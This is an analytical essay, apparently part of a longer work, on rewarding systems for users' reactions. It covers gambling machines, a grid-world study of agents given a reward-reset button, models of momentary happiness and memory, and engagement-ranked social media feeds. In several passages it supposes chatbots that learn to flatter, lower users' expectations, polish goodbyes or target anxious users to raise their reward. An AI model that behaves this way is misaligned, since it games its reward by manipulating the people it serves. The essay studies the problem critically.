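Most adults do not develop a gambling disorder. Pirritano, Plastino and colleagues (2014), in *Gambling Disorder during Dopamine Replacement Treatment in Parkinson's Disease*, put the prevalence at between 0.4% and 3.4% of adults. The rate is much higher among people who often play gambling machines. In 2010, Australia's Productivity Commission, a government advisory body, estimated that about 15% of people who played the machines at least weekly were problem gamblers, a broader category than a clinical diagnosis. These figures cannot show how many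 people the machines harmed, because people who already have a gambling problem are more likely to play every week.

A person's vulnerability also matters. *The Impact of Sound in Modern Multiline Video Slot Machine Play* cites research in which problem gamblers showed much higher arousal in a casino than other players. In the large Parkinson's study, patients with one of the four disorders were about twice as likely as others to report a family history of gambling problems (7.1% against 3.6%). More than 80% of the patients who took dopamine agonists had none of the disorders.

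Changing the machine, as in the sound experiments, and changing the player, as with the Parkinson's drugs, both affect gambling behaviour. It would therefore be a mistake to attribute compulsive gambling to the machine or the player alone. A design may be very harmful to a few people even if it is harmless to most.

Average spending on gambling machines can easily hide how much of the money comes from problem gamblers. The Productivity Commission estimated their share at around 40%. A system that learned to maximize spending would therefore get much of its reward from the people it harmed most, and it could concentrate on them even without any measure of vulnerability.

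### Software agents with a satisfaction button

An obvious remedy is to limit the reward, much as the powered wheelchair's target is a range of heart rates rather than a maximum. The reward from eating has a similar limit, since little hunger remains to relieve once the stomach is full.

*Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, November 2026) tested whether a limit is enough. Software agents had to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal in a small grid world. Each agent also had three artificial needs: to see new views, to pick things up and to open doors. Each need started at 0.5 and grew over time, up to a maximum of 1. The sum of their squares, called the drive, began at 3 × 0.5² = 0.75. At each step, the agent received a satiation reward equal to the fall in the drive, or a penalty if the drive rose.

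Each reward is the drop in drive since the previous step, so the rewards over an episode add up to the starting drive minus the final drive. If the drive goes from 0.75 to 0.40, then to 0.50 and 0.10, the rewards are +0.35, −0.10 and +0.40, which add up to 0.75 − 0.10 = 0.65. An agent that starts at 0.75 can collect at most 0.75 this way.

Metoyer then gave some agents an extra action that reset all their needs to zero, much like B-19's button. This action alone could not raise the total reward above 0.75, but reaching the goal added up to almost one more point. The best strategy was to use the reset once or twice and also reach the goal, for a total of at least 1.46 in the layouts Metoyer checked, with later rewards slightly discounted.

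The agents did not find this strategy. Across four versions of the experiment, agents without the button learned the task in 71 of 80 training runs, and agents with it in only two of 80. In a second task, the figures were 20 of 20 and none of 20. The results for one version show how much the button mattered:

| Reward | Runs that learned the task |
|---|---|
| Task reward only | 11 of 20 |
| Task and satiation rewards, no button | 20 of 20 |
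| Both rewards, free button | 1 of 20 |
| Both rewards, each press costs 0.01 | 3 of 20 |
| Both rewards, each press costs 0.1 | 20 of 20 |
| Both rewards, each press costs 1 | 20 of 20 |

The satiation reward helped when the agents had to earn it, but was worse than no satiation reward when they could get it freely by pressing a button.

These agents' behaviour stayed close to random, so calling them addicted would be misleading. Metoyer also warns against concluding that they had learned to tamper with their reward. An agent choosing at random among its seven actions would press the button on 14% of steps. In the version above, agents with the free button pressed it on only about 6% of steps, though in two versions with faster-growing needs they pressed it more often than a random agent would.

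Metoyer suggests, but did not test, that nearly random pressing was enough to keep the agents' needs low. The trained agents collected 93–96% of the maximum satiation reward, so they had little more to gain from it, and the frequent small changes in drive may have drowned out the rare reward for reaching the goal. If this is right, the agents failed because their needs were met too easily for them to learn anything else, unlike Olds's rats, which learned to press very well.

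Subtracting 0.1 points for each press fixed the problem. A random agent presses about 91 times in a full episode, so it would lose 9.1 points, far more than it could earn. With a penalty of 0.01, it would lose only 0.91 points. Under the larger penalty, agents nearly stopped pressing and every run succeeded, although they learned more slowly than agents without a button. Metoyer had predicted that they would keep pressing and that only three of 20 runs would succeed.

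This is encouraging, but the experiment covered two simple tasks and one learning algorithm. The penalty also worked because the software could identify every button press. A chatbot rewarded for its user's contentment doesn't flatter through a separate action, so its designers would have to recognise flattery before they could penalise it.

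## Momentary happiness and how a life goes

Clicks and return visits are mainly evidence of wanting, so a designer might instead ask users how happy they feel and use the answers as the reward. These answers seem much closer to what people care about, but momentary happiness depends heavily on what people were expecting and can change without much change in how their lives are going.

### Happiness and expectations

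Rutledge, Skandali and colleagues (2014), in *A computational and neural model of momentary subjective well-being*, asked 26 people in a brain scanner to make 150 choices between a certain amount of money and a gamble with two equally likely outcomes. One choice was between nothing and a gamble that would win 65p or lose 36p. After every two or three choices, they rated how happy they were at that moment, on a scale that the researchers converted to 0–100. Their money grew from £20 to £28.51 on average, but their happiness did not rise with it. The average rating was 60 at the start and 54 at the end, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

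An equation based on recent events predicted the ratings much better than total earnings did:

happiness = w₀ + w₁ Σ γ^(t−j) CRⱼ + w₂ Σ γ^(t−j) EVⱼ + w₃ Σ γ^(t−j) RPEⱼ

Here t is the current trial, and each Σ is a sum over all trials j so far. If the person chose the certain amount on trial j, CR is that amount and the other two terms are zero. If the person gambled, CR is zero, EV is the expected value of the gamble (the average of its two outcomes), and RPE, the reward prediction error, is the outcome minus EV. The baseline w₀ and the other three weights differ from person to person. The forgetting factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes older trials count for less. It averaged 0.61, so a reward from five trials ago had only 0.61⁵ ≈ 8% of the effect of a new one.

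Vanhasbroeck, Devos and colleagues (2021), in *Testing a computational model of subjective well-being*, repeated the experiment with 50 people. On a happiness scale from 0 to 1, with money in euros, their average weights were w₀ = 0.60, w₁ = 0.14, w₂ = 0.06 and w₃ = 0.15. With these weights, the same €1 win on the first trial can make a person happier or less happy, depending on what else could have happened:

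| Other possible outcome | Expected value | Prediction error | Happiness after winning €1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lose €1 | €0 | +€1 | 0.60 + 0 + 0.15 = 0.75 |
| Win nothing | €0.50 | +€0.50 | 0.60 + 0.03 + 0.075 = 0.705 |
| Win €3 | €2 | −€1 | 0.60 + 0.12 − 0.15 = 0.57 |

Together, the last two terms give a gamble a total effect of 0.15 × outcome − 0.09 × expected value. Expecting more makes a person happier before the outcome is known, but less happy afterwards for a given outcome. In another experiment, Rutledge and colleagues hid the results of half the gambles, and people still felt better after choosing a promising one.

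The equation explained 47% of the variation in the original participants' ratings and 54% in the replication. Rutledge and colleagues also put the task in a smartphone game, where 18,420 unpaid players gave more than 200,000 ratings. When they divided the players into 92 groups, all three weights were positive in every group. In *Dissociable roles of reward prediction error in the contrasting mood dynamics* (2026), Wang, Wang and colleagues added a term for gradual drift in mood. Their version explained 64–69% of the variation in three non-clinical samples and 47% in patients with mood and anxiety disorders.

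These results are impressive for such a simple equation, but the researchers fitted its weights to each person's own ratings. When Rutledge and colleagues used weights from the scanner experiment to predict ratings in the others, the typical figure was lower, though still above 23%. Vanhasbroeck and colleagues found that several rival equations did about as well, and that a simpler one without expectations worked best for 20% of their participants. They also caution that the equation is tied to gambling tasks, whereas real decisions seldom offer a certain outcome.

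Even in games, the size of the reward does not always matter. In *Momentary subjective well-being depends on learning and not reward*, Blain and Rutledge (2020) had 75 people bet on races between two cars. People could see the random prizes in advance but had to learn which car usually won. Their happiness depended more on how surprising a win or loss was than on how the prize compared with what they had expected.

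### Raising happiness without improving anything

A system rewarded for momentary happiness could therefore gain by lowering people's expectations. Rutledge and colleagues give the example of an airline that announces a one-hour delay after warning passengers of a 50% chance of a six-hour delay. Suppose each hour of delay is like losing €1, and passengers who hear the warning think the alternative is no delay. With the weights above, a one-hour delay without the warning would reduce happiness by 0.15. With the warning, passengers expect an average delay of three hours, so the warning and the one-hour delay together change happiness by 0.06 × (−3) + 0.15 × 2 = +0.12. The passengers end up happier than if the flight had left on time with no warning.

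While they wait for news, though, the warning lowers their happiness by 0.18. A system that measured happiness throughout would count this drop against the later relief, but one that collected ratings only after the good news would miss it.

Surprises also lose their effect if people learn to expect them. When expectations are accurate on average, pleasant and unpleasant surprises cancel out. To keep benefiting from pleasant surprises, a system would have to keep people's expectations too low, for example by persuading a job applicant before every interview that they have little chance.

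Gershman (2025), in *Subjective functions*, provides a useful way to express this. He proposes that artificial agents choose their own goals partly by how much pleasant surprise they expect, and shows that the discounted sum of future prediction errors is

U = V − V̂

where V is the true value of the agent's future and V̂ is the agent's current estimate of it. He argues that such an agent could not easily cheat by deceiving itself, since treating everything as rewarding would leave nothing to be surprised by. But a chatbot rewarded for its *user's* pleasant surprises could influence the user's estimate. If the user's prospects are worth 10 and the user estimates them at 8, then U is 2. If the chatbot persuades the user that they are worth only 3, U rises to 7, though the prospects are the same.

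A system rewarded for users' mood would earn more reward by surprising some people than others. Wang and colleagues found that mood responded less to prediction errors in people with more depression-specific traits, and more in people with more anxiety-specific traits. The correlations were weak, but a system with millions of users might still learn to give anxious people more ups and downs.

### What people remember

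A designer could ask people afterwards how an experience was, instead of interrupting them during it, but their answers may give little weight to how long it lasted.

The best-known demonstration is *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues, 1993), in which 32 male students held one hand in painfully cold water at 14 °C for 60 seconds. In another trial, they held the other hand in 14 °C water for 60 seconds, then kept it there for 30 more while the water warmed to about 15 °C, which was still unpleasant. When asked which trial they would rather repeat, 22 of the 32 chose the longer one, as did 24 of 37 in a second experiment.

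The students' discomfort at the 60-second mark was about 8.4 on a scale from 0 to 14, and it fell by an average of 2.65 during the longer trial's extra 30 seconds. If discomfort was constant for the first minute and then fell steadily, the longer trial involved about 40% more discomfort in total. But the average of the discomfort at the worst and last moments was 8.4 for the short trial and only about 7 for the long one. The peak-end rule, which uses this average, predicts the students' preference for the long trial, while the total predicts the opposite. Most of the students knew which trial had lasted longer but apparently did not consider it when choosing.

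In *Memories of colonoscopy*, Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman (2003) tested the idea on 682 patients having a colonoscopy. For a randomly chosen half, doctors left the tip of the instrument resting in the rectum for up to three minutes before removing it, which was uncomfortable but less painful than the rest of the procedure. Patients rated their pain every minute and their total discomfort afterwards.

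| | Ordinary procedure | Extended procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Pain in the last three minutes (0–10) | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| Remembered discomfort (0–10) | 4.9 | 4.4 |
| Returned for another colonoscopy | 48% | 53% |

The difference in memory is fairly convincing. The difference in return rates could be due to chance, since it became statistically significant only after the researchers adjusted for patients' medical history, the reason for the procedure and its findings. Remembered discomfort correlated at 0.56 with average pain, 0.44 with the worst pain and 0.33 with the final pain, but only 0.10 with duration. Patients' memories therefore reflected how intense the pain was throughout the procedure, but barely reflected how long it lasted.

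Later evidence supports the general pattern, within limits. Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues (2022), in *All's well that ends (and peaks) well*, combined many studies and found a large peak-end effect, stronger than the effect of duration. But in *Effect of the trajectory of exertional breathlessness on symptom recall and anticipation*, the worst moment of an exercise test explained 43% of the variation in remembered breathlessness among 47 people, and the last moment added nothing. *End-of-visit experience and patient trust in traditional Chinese medicine outpatient care* cites research in which the effect weakened after three to seven weeks, and a study of ordinary days in three countries in which people's overall rating of their day depended mostly on their average feeling and hardly at all on how the day ended.

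A rating at the end of a chat is therefore probably one of the riskier measures. Suppose one 20-minute conversation is mildly pleasant throughout, at 3 out of 10 every minute. Another rates 0 for 18 minutes, then ends with a minute of joking at 8 and a warm goodbye at 6. The first totals 60 and the second 14, but the second has the higher peak-end score (the average of the best minute and the last), at 7 compared with 3. A chatbot trained on such ratings could learn to improve its goodbyes while neglecting the rest of the conversation.

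### Adaptation

People also get used to lasting changes in their circumstances, which psychologists call hedonic adaptation. In the classic 1978 study, lottery winners were not significantly happier than other people and took less pleasure in everyday events. Gershman cites this study and the example of a favourite food becoming less pleasant as people keep eating it.

If adaptation were complete, a system rewarded for momentary happiness would have little incentive to make lasting improvements to anyone's life. Finding someone a better home would bring a few months of reward, while frequent small treats and surprises might bring more. But the 1978 study included only 22 winners, and later research on Swedish lottery players found that large prizes raised life satisfaction for more than a decade. Long-running German surveys found that many people do not fully return to their earlier level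 of satisfaction after losing a job or becoming disabled.

Researchers also disagree about what mood tracks. According to *Mood as Representation of Momentum*, mood reflects the cumulative effect of unexpected outcomes, so it rises when things are getting better and fades when they stay good. Carrillo, Benhamou and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the validity and reliability of computational phenotyping of mood*, describe an alternative in which mood reflects the average reward a person gets for their effort. On that view, steady good circumstances can keep someone happy, so an AI rewarded for people's mood would have more reason to provide them. Experiments that last an hour or two cannot show which view holds over years. But Carrillo and colleagues did find that baseline mood in these tasks was reasonably stable when 163 volunteers returned after two weeks.

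### Mood, life satisfaction and flourishing

Mood is how someone feels now. Life satisfaction is their judgement of their life as a whole, which researchers measure with questions such as "how happy are you with your life these days?" Flourishing is broader. Definitions vary, but most include good relationships, health, purpose and developing one's abilities. Other people can check some of these.

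How people feel in the moment, how satisfied they are with their lives, and how well their lives are going can differ. The parent of a newborn may be exhausted and irritable for months but deeply satisfied with life. A lonely man whose device persuaded him that he needs no friends might be both cheerful and satisfied, yet few people would say he was flourishing. Conversely, a student may feel frustrated by the practice that teaches them most.

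### Is momentary happiness what matters?

Some philosophers and economists would still measure well-being by adding up how people feel from moment to moment. This view goes back to Jeremy Bentham, who held that the greatest happiness of the greatest number is the measure of right and wrong. Its appeal is that people live through these moments, whereas a judgement about a whole life may depend on a faulty memory or a passing comparison with a neighbour. Kahneman and colleagues reasoned similarly that choosing the longer cold-water trial was a mistake, because adding pain to an experience cannot make it better. They doubted that anyone would have kept a hand in the water if offered a towel after 60 seconds.

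The philosopher Robert Nozick objected in 1974 that people care about more than how their lives feel from the inside. He imagined a machine that could give someone any experiences they liked while they floated in a tank. He thought most people would refuse to plug in for life because they want to do things, not just feel as if they had done them. Part of this reluctance may be a preference for the familiar. When Felipe De Brigard asked people to imagine they were already in such a machine, many chose to stay.

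The economist Amartya Sen has raised a further objection based on adaptation. People who have been poor or oppressed for a long time may learn to take pleasure in very little, so judging by their happiness would underestimate what they lack. In *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011), Kahneman wrote that he had changed his mind and now believed well-being includes more than momentary experience, partly because the goals people set for themselves matter so much to them.

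Nozick's and Sen's objections are persuasive, but designers of today's systems can reject a reward based on how a user feels during a chat without settling the dispute. Even Bentham's view counts how tired the user feels the morning after a late night of chatting. The dispute would matter much more for a machine as powerful as the one Hibbard imagined. If such a machine could keep everyone in drugged bliss for life, adding up their momentary happiness would give no reason to object.

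### Rewards over several time scales

The simplest improvement is to add up mood over months instead of minutes. Researchers can estimate this by experience sampling, in which people get phone prompts at random times to report how they feel. The prompts have to continue when people are not using the chatbot, so that it cannot earn more reward by making them miserable between conversations.

A broader reward could combine mood with measures that change more slowly, such as life satisfaction. Suppose a late-night chat raises a user's mood by 3 points that evening but lowers their life satisfaction a month later by 1, while a short chat raises both by 1. If mood has weight 1 and life satisfaction has weight w, the long chat scores 3 − w and the short one 1 + w, so the short chat scores higher only if w is greater than 1. Someone has to choose that weight, and both measures have weaknesses.

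| Time scale | Measurement | How a system could raise it without helping |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes to days | Mood at random times | Keep expectations low |
| Months | Life satisfaction | Persuade people to want less |
| Years | Health, friendships and progress toward goals people set in advance | Neglect whatever the designers did not measure |

*Teleology-Driven Affective Computing* (Yin, Liu and colleagues, 2025) makes the most ambitious proposal. It argues that emotions help people pursue their goals, so a system should find out which concern lies behind a feeling before responding to it. Grief after a death and sadness about bad grades, for example, call for different help. The paper proposes using experience sampling in daily life and staged events in virtual reality to build a large collection of personal records, linking people's beliefs, goals and actions to what happened afterwards.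 Agents would then practise on simulated people, learning to adapt to each person's changing concerns and to balance immediate concerns against long-term goals.

This is a research programme rather than a working system, and simulating people may be its hardest part. An agent that practises on simulated people can learn what is good for someone over ten years only if the simulation already represents it correctly. Yin and colleagues rightly want models of cause and effect instead of correlations. For instance, lonely people may talk to chatbots more, so a correlation between chatbot use and loneliness does not show whether chatbots help or harm them.

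Randomized experiments can answer that question, but they have to be large. A company would need about 6,300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an average difference of 0.1 points in life satisfaction, if individual scores have a standard deviation of 2. It would also have to wait months for the result, and by then it may have replaced the system. Training on such slow and noisy data would be very difficult. It may be better to use long-term measures to test systems instead of training them. A company could compare versions of a system on randomly chosen groups and withdraw any version that leaves people worse off six months later. The system would then have less opportunity to learn to manipulate the measure.

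## Social media feeds ranked by reactions

A social media company has to choose the next post before it can learn whether the last one did the user any lasting good, so it relies mainly on engagement, which includes clicks, likes, comments and time spent watching. Companies have optimized feeds for engagement for years, so feeds are probably the largest test so far of rewarding a system for its users' reactions. The evidence suggests that ranking by engagement can promote anger and that people use social media more than they want to, but the average effect on happiness appears to be small.

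### How ranking works

Software first narrows the posts a user could see to a few hundred candidates. A model then predicts how likely the user is to react to each candidate in various ways, mainly from how similar users reacted to similar posts. Each possible reaction has a weight, and the software adds up the weighted predictions:

score = Σ (weight of reaction × predicted probability of reaction)

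The post with the highest predicted engagement usually appears first. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, this prediction is the core of nearly every large platform's feed. Companies also adjust the ranking, for example to stop one person's posts from filling the feed.

The reaction used to rank a feed affects what creators post. YouTube once ranked videos by how likely people were to click on them, and creators responded with misleading or sexualized thumbnails. In 2012, it switched to ranking them by how long people were likely to watch.

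Like TAMER, the system that learns from praise, the basic formula counts only immediate reactions. It leaves out how the reader feels the next morning, because companies have no good way to trace long-term effects back to a single post. *A Comparative Survey Of Algorithmic Feed Recommendation System Designs*, by Edelson, Haugen and McCoy, describes social media feeds as designed to maximize usage rather than relevance.

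Facebook's weights became public through leaked documents. Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, report that under a system introduced in 2018, a like was worth one point, an emoji reaction five and a significant comment 30. Facebook then adjusted the points according to how the people involved were connected. Leaving that adjustment aside, suppose a user could see either a friend's holiday photo or a post attacking a politician, with these invented probabilities:

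| Reaction | Points | Holiday photo | Political attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 20% | 5% |
| "Love" emoji | 5 | 6% | 0% |
| "Angry" emoji | 5 | 0% | 12% |
| Significant comment | 30 | 1% | 2% |
| Score | | 0.80 | 1.25 |

The photo would get more reactions on average, but the political attack appears first because its reactions are worth more.

### Anger on Facebook

Facebook said the change was meant to improve people's lives. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, cited research suggesting that passively watching videos was worse for well-being than interacting with people, and said he expected people to spend less time on Facebook as a result. The documents also show a commercial motive, since comments, likes and shares had been declining.

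Facebook had some evidence for its new measure. A CNN report carried by KVIA describes surveys of more than 69,000 people in five countries about which kinds of feedback they found meaningful. Facebook used the answers to adjust the weight it gave to interactions between different people. But the surveys could not show what would happen once publishers and politicians began competing for points.

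As Facebook had expected, people spent less time on the site. The decline in comments slowed, and the number of daily users mostly improved. But in repeated surveys by Facebook's data scientists in the summer of 2018, many users said the quality of their feeds had fallen. The head of BuzzFeed, an online publisher, complained that divisive posts were spreading while articles on self-care and animals struggled. In Poland, one political party's social media team estimated that the new ranking had shifted its posts from half negative to 80% negative.

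A proxy can also fail because people adapt their posts to it. The companion device that counted smiles could choose only among its own actions, but a feed draws on posts by millions of people, who can learn what it rewards. Even if the ranking model never changed, they could fill the feed with posts that scored well but served readers badly.

According to Nieman Lab's (2021) summary of a Washington Post investigation, Facebook gave "love", "sad", "wow" and "angry" reactions five times the value of a like because they suggested that a post had made a greater emotional impression. This rewarded arousal (how strongly people felt) and ignored valence (whether the feeling was pleasant). One employee asked whether the weights would favour controversial posts over agreeable ones. In 2019, the company's data scientists confirmed that posts that attracted angry reactions were disproportionately likely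 to contain misinformation, toxic material and low-quality news.

Facebook eventually cut the angry emoji's weight to zero. Its data scientists found that users then saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence, and were just as active as before. In the example above, the political attack's score would fall from 1.25 to 0.65, and the holiday photo would appear first. But angry people also write comments. If the chance of a significant comment on the political attack were 3% instead of 2%, the post's score would be 0.95 and it would return to the top.

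Zuckerberg was less willing to accept changes that might reduce engagement. Facebook had stopped boosting political and health posts that were likely to be shared through long chains of users, and early tests showed that this reduced false content. In 2020, an employee proposed extending this change to other kinds of content. According to her memo, Zuckerberg was open to testing the idea but would not launch it if it substantially reduced the interactions the company was trying to increase.

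These documents are valuable because outsiders rarely see such tests, but they include only what Frances Haugen, a former employee, took from the company. They also cannot show how much of the anger the ranking caused. A Facebook spokesman told Hagey and Horwitz that some political divisions had been growing for decades before the company existed.

### What Twitter's ranking added

An independent audit of Twitter separated the effect of ranking from people's own choices about whom to follow. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) recruited 806 American users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets the ranking algorithm selected for each user, while hiding the page from the user. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed.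 Participants then answered questions about all these tweets in random order.

The table shows how the algorithm's tweets differed from the most recent ones, in standard deviations:

| Participants' answers | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Wish to see more tweets like this | +0.06 | −0.18 |

If the ratings followed a bell curve, a difference of 0.47 would mean the average tweet chosen by the algorithm was angrier than about 68% of the most recent tweets. The algorithm's selections also expressed more hostility toward readers' political opponents or allies, and made readers feel worse about their opponents.

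Milli and colleagues had predicted that the algorithm's tweets would make readers happier and less angry, because they assumed that pleasant feelings bring people back. Readers did feel slightly happier, by 0.12 standard deviations, but they also felt angrier, sadder and more anxious. One would expect a system that selects for arousal to increase all four emotions.

Overall, people slightly preferred the ranked feed's tweets to the most recent ones, but they liked its political tweets less. Twitter's own experiments had found that the ranked feed increased the time people spent on the site. Extra time is therefore a poor guide to whether people value what they see, at least for political tweets.

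One remedy is to rank tweets by what people say they want. Milli and colleagues simulated this by picking, from the roughly 20 tweets each person had rated, the ten that person most wanted to see. These selections contained less anger and made readers happier. They were also less partisan, but mainly because they left out tweets from the reader's political opponents, and they contained about as much hostility toward those opponents as the algorithm's selections did. People may sincerely prefer a feed in which only the other side is attacked. Breaking ties between equally wanted tweets in favor of the less hostile one greatly reduced this hostility.

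The participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey, and they rated tweets one by one instead of scrolling past most of them. Momentary anger may also have no lasting effect. In an experiment around the 2020 US election, Andrew Guess and colleagues gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months. These users spent much less time on the platforms, but their hostility toward political opponents did not change significantly. Milli and colleagues point out that such an experiment cannot detect any effect of ranking on what everyone else writes.

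A later experiment did find an effect on attitudes. In 2025, Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues reported reordering the feeds of 1,256 X users for ten days during the 2024 presidential campaign. Showing people fewer posts hostile to opponents or democratic norms made them about two points warmer toward the opposing party on a 100-point scale, and showing them more made them cooler by a similar amount. These small changes resulted directly from the order of posts. Switching to a chronological feed may do less because it does not specifically remove hostile posts.

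### An impulsive self and a reflective self

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) use a model to explain why people would spend more time on something without getting more from it. Each user in the model has two selves: a reflective self that decides whether to open the app and can judge whether the visit is worthwhile, and an impulsive self that just reacts to whatever is on the screen.

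Each item is worth v to the reflective self until it has had enough. After each item, there is a probability q that it is still interested. Spending the same time on something else would be worth W. But there is also a probability p, after each item, that the impulsive self moves straight on to the next one, whether or not the reflective self wants to leave. Kleinberg and colleagues show that the average visit then has

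items viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

In both equations, the part with q covers the items the user wants, and the part with p covers those the user views only on impulse.

Suppose v is 1.5, W is 1 and q is 0.9. The user wants ten items on average, and each is worth 0.5 more than the alternative, for a total benefit of 5. If the company makes its content harder to put down without making it any better, only p changes:

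| Pull on the impulsive self (p) | Items viewed | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.85 | 0 | 0 |

From the first row to the third, use rises by 40% while the benefit falls by 80%. At 0.85, a visit would do more harm than good (5 − 5.67 = −0.67), so the reflective self stops opening the app. The company would see the customer's use grow steadily and then suddenly stop.

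The company could also have reached 14 items by making its content better. If p stayed at 0 and q rose to about 0.93, the user would again view 14 items, but the benefit would be 7. Visits are the same length in both cases, so the company cannot tell from their length which change it has made.

Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the company wants to benefit its users. The company fails because it treats what users do as evidence of what they want, like a host who keeps refilling a bowl of potato chips because the guests keep emptying it. The problem would therefore remain even if companies stopped caring about advertising. But appealing to impulse can help users if the content that is harder to put down is also more valuable. The benefit can then rise at first and fall only when the company appeals to impulse more strongly.

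In a leaked presentation described by Gizmodo, a Facebook employee argued that ranking increased the time people spent on Facebook while the overall quality of their experience declined.

The model probably overstates people's self-control. Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the reflective self always decides whether to open the app and correctly predicts how the visit will go. Someone who picks up a phone 40 times a day without thinking does not fit this description, and might not quit when the benefit disappeared. They also leave out habit, in which past use increases the desire for more. Unpredictable rewards, like those of a slot machine, might strengthen the habit.

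### Paying people to stop

The economist Hunt Allcott and colleagues measured habit and self-control in experiments. Before the 2018 US midterm elections, they recruited Facebook users who were willing to deactivate their accounts for four weeks in exchange for $102, and paid a randomly chosen group of them to do so. Those who deactivated gained about an hour a day, some of which they spent with family and friends or watching television alone.

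The well-being of people paid to stay off Facebook for a month improved by about 0.09 standard deviations, which would move a typical person from the 50th to about the 54th percentile. They also became less politically polarized but knew less about the news. Several weeks after the payments ended, they still reported using the Facebook app about 22% less than the comparison group. This suggests that they had been using Facebook more than they wanted. They may have lost a habit, or learned that they missed Facebook less than they had expected.

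In a 2022 study, Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song tried to distinguish habit from weak self-control. About 2,000 Americans installed an app that recorded their use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. For three weeks, the researchers offered some of them $50 for each hour they cut from their average daily use. This group reduced its use by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. It still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the comparison group in the three weeks after the payments stopped, and 12 minutes a day less in the three weeks after that. The researchers interpret this as evidence of habit, because using the apps less in one period reduced use later.

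To measure self-control, they let other participants set daily limits on their own future use, without paying them to do so. These participants' use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%. A person who expects to stop at the right moment has no reason to set a limit, so many of them apparently did not trust themselves to stop.

Allcott and colleagues combined these results in an economic model and estimated that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use. For someone who spends 150 minutes a day on these apps, that would be about 47 minutes. This estimate comes closer to measuring compulsive use than total hours do, because it concerns use that people would rather avoid. But it depends on the model's assumptions. It is also an average share of use, not the share of users who are addicted, and it doesn't show that the unwanted minutes seriously harm people.

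Larger experiments have found smaller effects on mood. In 2025, Allcott and colleagues reported on about 35,000 Facebook and Instagram users studied before the 2020 election. People who left Facebook for six weeks scored 0.06 standard deviations better on an index of happiness, anxiety and depression than people who left for only one week. For Instagram, the difference was 0.04. Also in 2025, Laura Lemahieu and colleagues combined ten studies of breaks from social media, with 4,674 participants, and found no significant effect on positive feelings, negative feelings or life satisfaction.

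These findings are compatible with a small average benefit from quitting, but probably not with a large one for the typical adult. They also do not isolate the effect of ranking, because a person who leaves Facebook gives up notifications, videos and contact with friends as well as the ranking algorithm. The effects might be quite different if everyone left at once, since a person who leaves alone may miss out on what friends are still doing there.

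### The Los Angeles verdict

In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury considered whether the design of these products had harmed one user. ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026) reports that the plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman identified as Kaley, said she had become addicted to social media as a child and that this had worsened her mental health struggles. She sued Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, and Google's YouTube. TikTok and Snap, the owner of Snapchat, were also defendants but settled before the trial.

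Section 230, a US law from 1996, protects internet companies from liability for what other people post. Kaley's lawyers therefore focused on design features such as autoplay, which starts the next video automatically, and argued that they could make people use the platforms for longer and less intentionally. In the terms of Kleinberg and colleagues' model, autoplay makes it easier for the impulsive self to keep watching. YouTube argued that it was a video service, not social media, and both companies repeatedly asked whether the case conflicted with Section 230.

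After a five-week trial, the jury found that negligence by both companies was a substantial factor in harming Kaley. It awarded her $3 million in damages and recommended another $3 million in punitive damages.

*Meta, YouTube Seek New Trial in Bellwether in Addiction Liability Case* (2026) reports that Meta and Google asked for a new trial or for a judgment in their favour despite the verdict. Judge Carolyn Kuhl refused on 9 June, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026). Both companies filed notices of appeal in July and were expected to present their arguments later.

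The verdict could influence thousands of similar lawsuits, but the next trial in Los Angeles ended in settlements. Two teenagers had said that addictive design caused their depression, anxiety and eating disorders. Reuters' *Snap settles with two teens during trial* (2026) reports that Snap settled on 2 November, about a week after jury selection began. Meta, TikTok and YouTube had already settled, so no jury weighed the evidence.

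### Is it addiction?

The verdict revived the dispute over the word "addiction". Techdirt's *The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Are Built On A Scientific Premise* (2026), an opinion article critical of the lawsuits, quotes the clinical psychologist Jacqueline Nesi describing both sides. Critics of the word say the evidence that social media creates a true neurological dependency is weak and inconsistent. They say that studies rely on self-reports, that other researchers have not replicated the findings, and that many heavy users show no serious impairment unless they already had other problems.

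Researchers who favour the word "addiction" argue that compulsive use of social media resembles other addictions closely enough to justify a diagnosis. A diagnosis could help people get treatment even if brain scans showed nothing unusual. Psychiatrists already recognise gambling disorder, which has no blood test.

Nesi thinks "addiction" may be the right word for a small number of people who cannot stop despite significant impairment, but not for the vast majority of users. She argues that keeping the term narrow strengthens the case against the companies, because calling ordinary use an addiction shifts attention from design to diagnosing individuals. Her position seems the most reasonable, since Allcott and colleagues' experiments support the claim that many people use social media more than they would like, but not that most of them have a disorder.

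The jury found that two companies' negligence had contributed substantially to one woman's harm. Jurors in a civil case decide whether a claim is more likely true than not, based on the evidence about the people involved. The case did not require this jury to settle the scientific question, and it did not estimate how often such harm occurs or how much of it comes from ranking by engagement. Another jury could reach a different conclusion about another user without contradicting this one.

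Experiments, by contrast, can estimate an average effect, but a few people may be seriously harmed even when the average is small. If Facebook made 5% of its users one standard deviation worse off and had no effect on the rest, the average harm would be 0.05 standard deviations, close to the difference in the 2020 Facebook experiment. The average would be the same if nearly everyone were very slightly worse off. The participants in that experiment were also adults, whereas Kaley said she became addicted as a child.

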